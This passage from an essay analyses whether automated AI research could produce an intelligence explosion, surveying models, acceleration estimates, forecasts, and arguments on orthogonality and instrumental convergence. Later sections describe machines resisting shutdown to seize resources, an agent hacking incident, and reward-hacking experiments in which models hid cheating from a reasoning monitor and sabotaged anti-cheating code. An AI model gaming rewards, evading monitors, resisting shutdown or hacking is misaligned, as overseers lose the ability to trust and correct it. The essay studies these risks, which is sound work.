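Links between fields can make up for some of these obstacles. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models research sectors that feed into one another, such as software and chip design. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, which is enough. (In a general network, acceleration can sustain itself if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these numbers exceeds 1.) Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software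 and hardware research could set off an explosion even if some tasks were not automated. However, this feedback loop would be slower than one through software alone, because new chips take time to produce.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how improvements passing between laboratories can make the whole group accelerate, even if no single laboratory has a strong enough feedback loop to accelerate by itself. A regulator who examined each laboratory separately would miss this.

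### Slow training runs

A leading model can take three months or more to train, and an improvement discovered halfway through may have to wait for the next model. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, or by shortening training with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach could shorten the wait.

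Burtsev's model suggests that the delay affects how fast an acceleration would be more than whether there is one. It uses a "reproduction number", similar to the number of people whom each infected person infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round. The formula doesn't include the length of a round, so a three-month training run would slow the acceleration, as a long incubation period slows an epidemic, but wouldn't prevent it. It also doesn't include the ordinary pace of research, so a company that makes fast progress because it has many chips and excellent staff may still have an R below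 1.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do part of the research. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the labour and compute that go into research. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They find that capability, measured on Epoch's capabilities index, rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. For AI research to accelerate by itself, each point has to add at least 15% to research effort, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

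For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each point brought about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below 15%.

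The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Programming is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research as a whole. Both points put the true average below 9%.

But the threshold may be too high as well. It is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Changing only that number raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The calculation shows what to measure, but the available data can't establish whether the companies are above or below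 the threshold.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. Newer evidence supports them. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and METR published its findings in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

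Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result also depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

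If AI progress is now twice as fast, AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than two times. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises Cotra's guess for the labour speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

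Estimates of how much extra research labour speeds up AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity, ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing.

Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new method like this can raise the pace once without raising it further. In Cotra's account, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. If the doubled pace held, the feedback loop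 would be getting stronger, but it might still need new inputs to keep running. A second doubling, without faster growth in chips or staff, would be much harder to explain unless the acceleration was sustaining itself.

More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues report that experts on the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same evidence differently.

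### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most developed case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that what is known about growth is evidence against it. Good ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. Large increases in computing power have also brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, performance has risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

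Research can get much harder and still yield enough to sustain an acceleration, provided that its products can do the research. Thorstad cites a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping chip density doubling at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That is a little over four doublings of the workforce, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so by the formula above, r for chips would be about 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate by itself because people designed the chips, and the number of people didn't double whenever chip density did.

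Thorstad's point about modest gains is more troublesome, because it challenges the assumption that better software brings a proportionate increase in research labour. Chalmers had answered a similar worry by arguing that small differences in ability can have enormous effects. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would not have. This example shows that a gain in ability can sometimes have a huge effect, but not that each further gain would.

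Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is a better reply. Their index also rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Research could still accelerate if each extra point on the index increased research effort by a large enough percentage, and 15% would be enough. Companies can measure whether the increase is that large.

The objection is strongest against the claim that growth will continue until machines are far more capable than people. That would require r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and no one has evidence about r at those levels of capability. The objection is weaker against an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, which requires only a few years' worth of progress within months. Thorstad also wrote before AI agents were doing most of the coding at leading companies. His demand for strong evidence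 is still fair, but there is now more of it.

### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Under the r condition, even full automation might not lead to the explosion that Good expected. Suppose a company automates all of its research, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that r is 0.5. The sudden increase in labour might cut the time for software to double in quality from six months to one. But the next doubling would take 1.4 months, then 2, then 2.8, then 4. The company would get through five doublings in about 11 months instead of two and a half years, but the tenth doubling alone would take almost two years. During the first few months, observers might well conclude that an unstoppable explosion had begun.

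Acceleration can also sustain itself before automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues' condition can be met with people still in the process, as long as they don't hold it up. In Burtsev's terms, a laboratory where people quickly approve and integrate good AI work can have a stronger loop than a fully automated one whose results often fail. Waiting for full automation before worrying could therefore be too late.

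The hypothetical company with a million AI researchers has fully automated its research by definition, and it would probably get a large initial burst of progress. It is less certain that progress would keep accelerating. The central estimates of r suggest that it would, but they come from years when compute was growing quickly. The AI researchers also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments, so adding researchers could leave less compute for testing their ideas.

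The company could test this by holding its chips fixed and timing each doubling of its software's efficiency. If each doubling takes less time than the last, r is above 1.

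## Estimating how fast and how far an explosion would go

If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. That leaves open whether AI progress would be ten times as fast within one year or within ten, and how capable AI would be when the acceleration ended. Both depend on how much of AI development is automated, how soon one improvement can help with the next, and how much room for improvement is left.

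### Software, chip designs and chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, classifies explosions by the work that AI has to take over. In a "software" explosion, AI does the work of AI researchers and the chips stay as they are. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI also does the research of companies that design AI chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (such as TSMC) and build machines for the chip factories (such as ASML). In a "full-stack" explosion, robots also build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials.

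Chips improve more slowly than software, but better chips make it more likely that progress keeps accelerating, and they raise the limit on how far it can go. Forethought measures that limit in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Software that needs half the compute for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Type of explosion | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
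|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| AI-technology | Getting new technology into factories and making the chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | Also the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Building new factories (years) | 90% | 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold with all of the sun's energy | Also mining, construction and energy companies, with China and the Gulf states likely to take part |

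Forethought describes these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The trillionfold (10¹²) figure for software starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ computing operations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴ operations, so software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by catching up with the brain. Forethought then guesses that a further ten-millionfold gain is possible. If effective compute keeps raising capability as it has so far, the trillionfold gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

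Nobody has a good way to check estimates of how far AI efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about this for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and asked others to review the answers. One of the two researchers later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much wider than their simulations allowed, which makes very large explosions more likely than they had estimated.

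One type of explosion can also lead to another. In a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves quickly, slows down after a thousandfold gain, and speeds up again once AI has automated chip research and production. Observers who saw the slowdown might wrongly conclude that the explosion was over. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips so much sooner that nobody notices a slowdown.

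The hypothetical company with a million AI researchers has no robots or chip factories, so on its own it could set off only a software explosion. This type of explosion has the shortest delays and requires the least cooperation from others.

### How soon progress would be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues calculate a timetable for a software explosion. They start from the recent pace, at which better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With their average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and so on. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the times together:

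4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, software is 2⁹ = 512 times as good as at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first four doublings take about 12.5 months instead of 18 at the original pace, a speedup that hardly looks like an explosion. The next five take less than five months instead of almost two years.

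The result depends heavily on r. If q is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before, the time until progress is ten times as fast is about 0.9 × 4.5 ÷ (1 − q) months. Keeping β at 1.01 and changing only λ gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% | 4 | 9 months |
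| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' average) | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | 16 | 2.6 years |
| 1.1 | 93% | 33 | 5 years |
| 1.05 | 97% | 66 | 10 years |
| 1 | 100% | – | Never |

The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so even if one of them is right, the wait could be anywhere from nine months to two and a half years. If r is only slightly above 1, software may reach its limits before progress becomes ten times as fast. With r at 1.05, that speedup would take 66 doublings, while a trillionfold improvement is only about 40. Chan and colleagues also note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

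The timetable could be too slow, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial burst a company would get from suddenly having millions of researchers. It could also be too fast, because it leaves out shortages of compute and data. From the third doubling onwards, it also has software quality doubling in less time than it now takes to train a leading model.

### Why the length of each round matters

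In Chan and colleagues' equation, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. If the doublings in their timetable kept getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Ord shows how much this result depends on leaving out the generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes.

Suppose that round n takes a time Tₙ and raises capability A by an amount ΔAₙ. Ord proves that A grows without bound in finite time if and only if

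T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up to more than any finite amount. If only finitely many rounds fit, capability stays finite however large each gain is. For example, if each round adds the square of the current capability, capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time.

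Even very small gains can produce a singularity, meaning infinite capability in finite time, if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If round n takes 1/n of a year, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability multiplies enormously each round. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year instead, the total time is finite, and capability becomes infinite within it even if the gains shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓ and so on, because those gains still add up without limit.

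Yudkowsky's example of computers that design faster computers, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had modelled in 1985, meets both conditions. Speed doubles in every round, and the rounds take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total, so speed would become infinite after four years. A minimum round length rules out this singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. If no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and every later round also takes ¼ of a year. Speed is then 32 times the original after four years, 512 times after five and about 500 million times after ten. Without the feedback loop, it would have risen 32-fold in those ten years.

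Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. People or AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but they need months to design a better pre-training method and decades to replace today's method of printing chips. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also made progress.

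Generation time, the interval between new models, can be longer than the time it takes software quality to double. A company that releases a model every three months can double its software's quality every few weeks on average, if each model is many times better than the last. But waiting for each new model does slow the acceleration. If the company in Chan and colleagues' example can use its discoveries only when it finishes a new model, every three months, the same λ and β give a 512-fold improvement in a little over two years instead of 17 months.

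A rising growth rate therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity is coming, because later rounds might behave differently. He suggests that companies report their generation times to regulators.

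### Whether a million researchers can share the work

Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) points out that the usual models allow for some duplicated effort but set no limit on how fast progress can be with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

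Trammell therefore treats methods of dividing and combining research as a separate technology. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. If these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than AI itself, an explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects an explosion of some kind anyway, but argues that we can't establish its timing from historical estimates of r.

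The hypothetical company's million copies would be easier to coordinate than a million people, since new copies start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and results. But they would tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied when extra AI agents stop helping, but researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

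### The phases of an explosion and where it could stop

Ord describes how an explosion might go if there is a minimum generation time, meaning a limit on how short each round of improvement can be. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the only period in which capability grows faster than exponentially. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

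Progress would be faster than ever when growth returned to exponential, but an observer could easily think the explosion was ending because the growth rate had stopped rising.

A simple equation for the last two phases is

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When capability is a thousandth of K, the ceiling reduces the growth rate by only 0.1%. At half of K, the growth rate has fallen by half. So early measurements contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

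Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. The available matter and energy may also limit how much intelligence is achievable. The best possible silicon chip may fall far below that limit, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack information that people rarely write down. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that stop it before it reaches any of these ceilings.

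Forethought expects chips to improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, or about a millionfold if they approach the physical limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs. An explosion could therefore end at very different levels depending on which limit stopped it, and the AI it produced would not necessarily be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### Faster is not always smarter

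An explosion might also produce machines that are extremely fast without being much more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated world in which everything, including the inhabitants, runs faster and faster. The inhabitants notice no change, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. People outside soon find the activity too fast to follow, but nobody in the simulation has become smarter. If the inhabitants speed up but their surroundings don't, they have more time to think about each observation, so their decisions improve. But there is probably a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking longer about the same information.

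Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which is more than the term means here. He considers whether intelligence has a maximum that would prevent such a rise. Tic-tac-toe skill clearly has a maximum, since a faster computer can't improve a program that already plays perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes so much computing that programs can only get closer to it. On Hutter's 0-to-1 scale of general intelligence, the maximum belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power.

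Even if intelligence has a maximum, people may not be close to it. Hutter doubts that they are but can't rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide who wins a contest, just as a split second can decide a race.

Hutter thought an explosion on fixed hardware was implausible even with better algorithms, because a mind with limited computing power has limited intelligence. This is a weak objection to a software explosion in the sense used here, because the limit may be very high, and years of progress could still happen within months before AI reached it.

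Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by modifying itself. He starts with a formula from Bostrom, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential, which Benthall calls an explosion. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

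Benthall then looks at prediction, which almost every kind of intelligent work requires. A machine that predicts by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It can't sensibly choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Better data would help without any such limit, but the machine has to get them from the world. He concludes that people should worry less about self-improving machines and more about who controls data, though he grants that his argument isn't decisive.

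The argument shows that self-improvement has limits, but not that present systems are near them. If people learn with 100,000 times less computing than the first human-level AI will need, algorithms can still improve a great deal. Researchers can also improve a system's starting assumptions by testing different network designs, since some designs learn much more than others from the same data.

The point about data is stronger, but it applies less to AI research than to fields such as medicine, because AI research can generate much of its own data. The hypothetical company could therefore make its copies far better at AI research while they stayed at the level of ordinary professionals in work that depends on slow or expensive evidence.

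### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Davidson and Houlden base their forecast mainly on how quickly AI software has become more efficient. Forethought reports their central estimate of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table above, an r of 1.2 means each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after 2.6 years. At the low end of the range, there is no sustained acceleration.

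The AI Futures Project instead bases its forecast on research taste. In the central case of its December 2025 model, better taste alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings got shorter. The model also includes growth in compute, so AI could reach superintelligence quickly even without a self-sustaining acceleration. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

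Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers, while the AI Futures Project asks how much more an AI with better research taste would learn from each experiment. The project's forecasts depend on how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland calls this "by far the most important parameter for takeoff", meaning the period of rapid progress after automation. In the spring of 2026, he set it at 2.1, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo set it at 3. According to the AI Futures Project, when Lifland changed only that number in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the forecast time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from one year to 1.75.

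The forecasters' estimates have since moved a little closer together. In the AI Futures Project's latest update, Lifland estimates 2.3, Brendan Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo still 3. Lifland raised his estimate because of preliminary results from a forthcoming P-Zero Research test, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. This may not hold for messier research. In Epoch AI's November tests, even newer models had trouble identifying the important findings.

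The same update makes very fast takeoffs less likely for a different reason. The model now simulates training runs, whereas in earlier versions the company benefited from new algorithms without retraining its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead cites retraining as an example of a delay that forecasters can easily overlook. To allow for other such delays, he assumes that in a quarter of cases the step from Automated Coder to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI takes at least six months.

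All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. A forecast is easier to test if it states a generation time and the length of successive doublings, because observers can compare both with what happens. If it gives only a date for superintelligence, it could be wrong for years before anyone knew.

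### Why speed adds to the danger

Suppose people need a month to notice a fault, find its cause and fix it. At the start of Chan and colleagues' timetable, software gets about 17% better in that time. Once progress is ten times as fast, software improves almost fivefold in a month, so the company might replace a system with a very different one before people finish investigating it. Chan and colleagues add that people may also lose the expertise to find such faults as they do less of the research.

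Larger jumps between models also make it harder for society to learn how to deal with AI, since it often learns this about a technology from the damage that early versions do. If one model is too weak to do much harm and its successor can do an enormous amount, there is no version in between to learn from. Ord points out that none of this requires the pace to keep rising. If AI sped progress up tenfold and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

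Accelerating progress also turns a small lead in time into a large lead in software. Suppose a rival follows the same timetable three months behind the leader. At today's pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. After 17 months of accelerating progress, it is about 15 times as good. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

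Such a lead may not last. If both companies face the same ceiling, the rival catches up once the leader's progress levels off. The leader would then have its greatest advantage for only a few months, and the danger would depend on what the company, or its machines, could do in that time.

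## Checking the conditions that make a capable machine dangerous

A machine isn't dangerous merely because it is very capable or because its developer has a long lead. For a machine to bring about a catastrophe by pursuing some aim, five conditions have to hold together:

1. It has enough ability at the tasks that bring power.
2. It works towards harmful aims, either its own or its owner's.
3. It has the means to act on the world, directly or through people.
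4. No opponent is able to stop it.
5. Nobody gets the chance to correct the error before the damage is permanent.

This danger requires all five conditions, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who is 99% sure that people would correct the error in time should put the danger at 1% at most, even if the other four conditions are certain.

A machine may be able to bring about a condition that is missing, so a condition is reliably absent only if it would stay absent while the machine was working to bring it about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An intelligent agent with harmful aims might try to spread, and if it lacked money or computing power, it could look for ways to get them.

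### Enough ability

The abilities that matter are the ones that bring power. Bostrom lists these as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence, and Benthall repeats the list. Carlsmith adds that a dangerous machine must make and carry out plans, and must understand reasonably well what it could gain from power over people and its surroundings. AlphaFold is superhuman at its one task, but it has neither property.

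Current systems have some of these abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were good enough at planning and hacking to break into Hugging Face, an incident that METR (2026) investigated.

### Whether intelligence would bring good aims

A machine with no harmful aims of its own would still be disastrous if it obeyed an owner who had them. That risk doesn't depend on a theory of what machines would pursue. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) uses this point against critics who think the danger disappears if any assumption in a long chain fails.

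In 2012 Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and used it to argue against relying on the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that it is wrong to harm people. A stronger chess program finds better moves than a weaker one, but both have the same goal of winning. Likewise, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except making paperclips.

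The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes switching between this claim and a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, makes the stronger claim openly in *The Problem* (2024), which argues that a superintelligent AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods would be human extinction. The stronger claim needs evidence about what training produces, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide.

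### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that even the basic argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence doesn't work. They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people couldn't control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, which comes from Good's argument, is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. That range includes asking whether one's goals are worth having, which sometimes leads people to change them. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If both premises are about general intelligence,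 the second becomes doubtful because the machine might think about its goals and improve them. The first becomes doubtful if both are about instrumental intelligence, since a program that only searches for good moves in the board game Go never considers anything outside the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go machine far better than today's. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a machine that can think of all this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

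Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider any thought a person can, but that such thoughts needn't change what it does. It might know that killing people increases suffering and be unaffected, because its goal has nothing to do with suffering. It would judge any other goal by its present one, which is the only standard it has. A paperclip machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would usually keep its original goal. On this view all intelligence is instrumental, including the ability to think about goals, so both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

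The same reasoning implies that the machine would change its goal if doing so served its current goal well enough. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. The paperclip machine calculates that agreeing would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself to have the new goal.

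Häggström grants that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover it, and that whoever discovers it will act on it. Even then, people might not be safe, because if the objectively right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure than people do.

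Häggström's reply deals with the charge of ambiguity, because the argument requires only a machine that can understand a moral claim without acting on it. The reply's weakness is its assumption that the machine has one stable final goal, which Häggström admits makes part of his reasoning circular. Trained neural networks may not have such a goal. If their aims shift with circumstances, more intelligence still wouldn't guarantee good aims, but the machine might not defend its bad ones either. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage, so their objection doesn't show that condition 2 will fail.

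### Instrumental convergence

Most goals that anyone would give a machine, such as making paperclips, sound harmless. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom developed, explains how such a goal could lead to harm. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and getting resources. Omohundro's example is a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It would play better with more computing power, it needs electricity, and it can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to take resources and resist its owners.

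In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically. They defined power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and set out to show that most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, keeping running is best in three cases out of four. If the running machine can choose among 99 outcomes, keeping running is best in 99 cases out of 100.

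In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people infer too much from such results. That power is useful for many goals doesn't show that agents would pursue it, much less that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI system could find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it.

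This is a good objection. The toy case shows only that continuing to run is useful, and it assumes all goals are equally likely, whereas developers choose training methods to favour some goals over others. The argument for catastrophe depends on a machine that gives little or no weight to what happens to people, and the mathematics doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that today's language models understand people too well to go badly wrong. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons. But a model that gives a good answer about an imaginary case may still behave badly when following a rule would keep it from finishing a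 task.

### What experiments show about the aims of trained systems

Many of the relevant experiments study reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this behavior is hard to train away and may spread beyond the original task.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues had a monitor read a model's written reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor could detect cheating. When the researchers also rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, models trained enough on this reward kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.

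In the second, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code meant to prevent cheating. The researchers had given the models information about how to cheat, so they tested what cheating can lead to, not how often it begins. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat the experiments with open models and training methods, since outsiders lacked access to Anthropic's.

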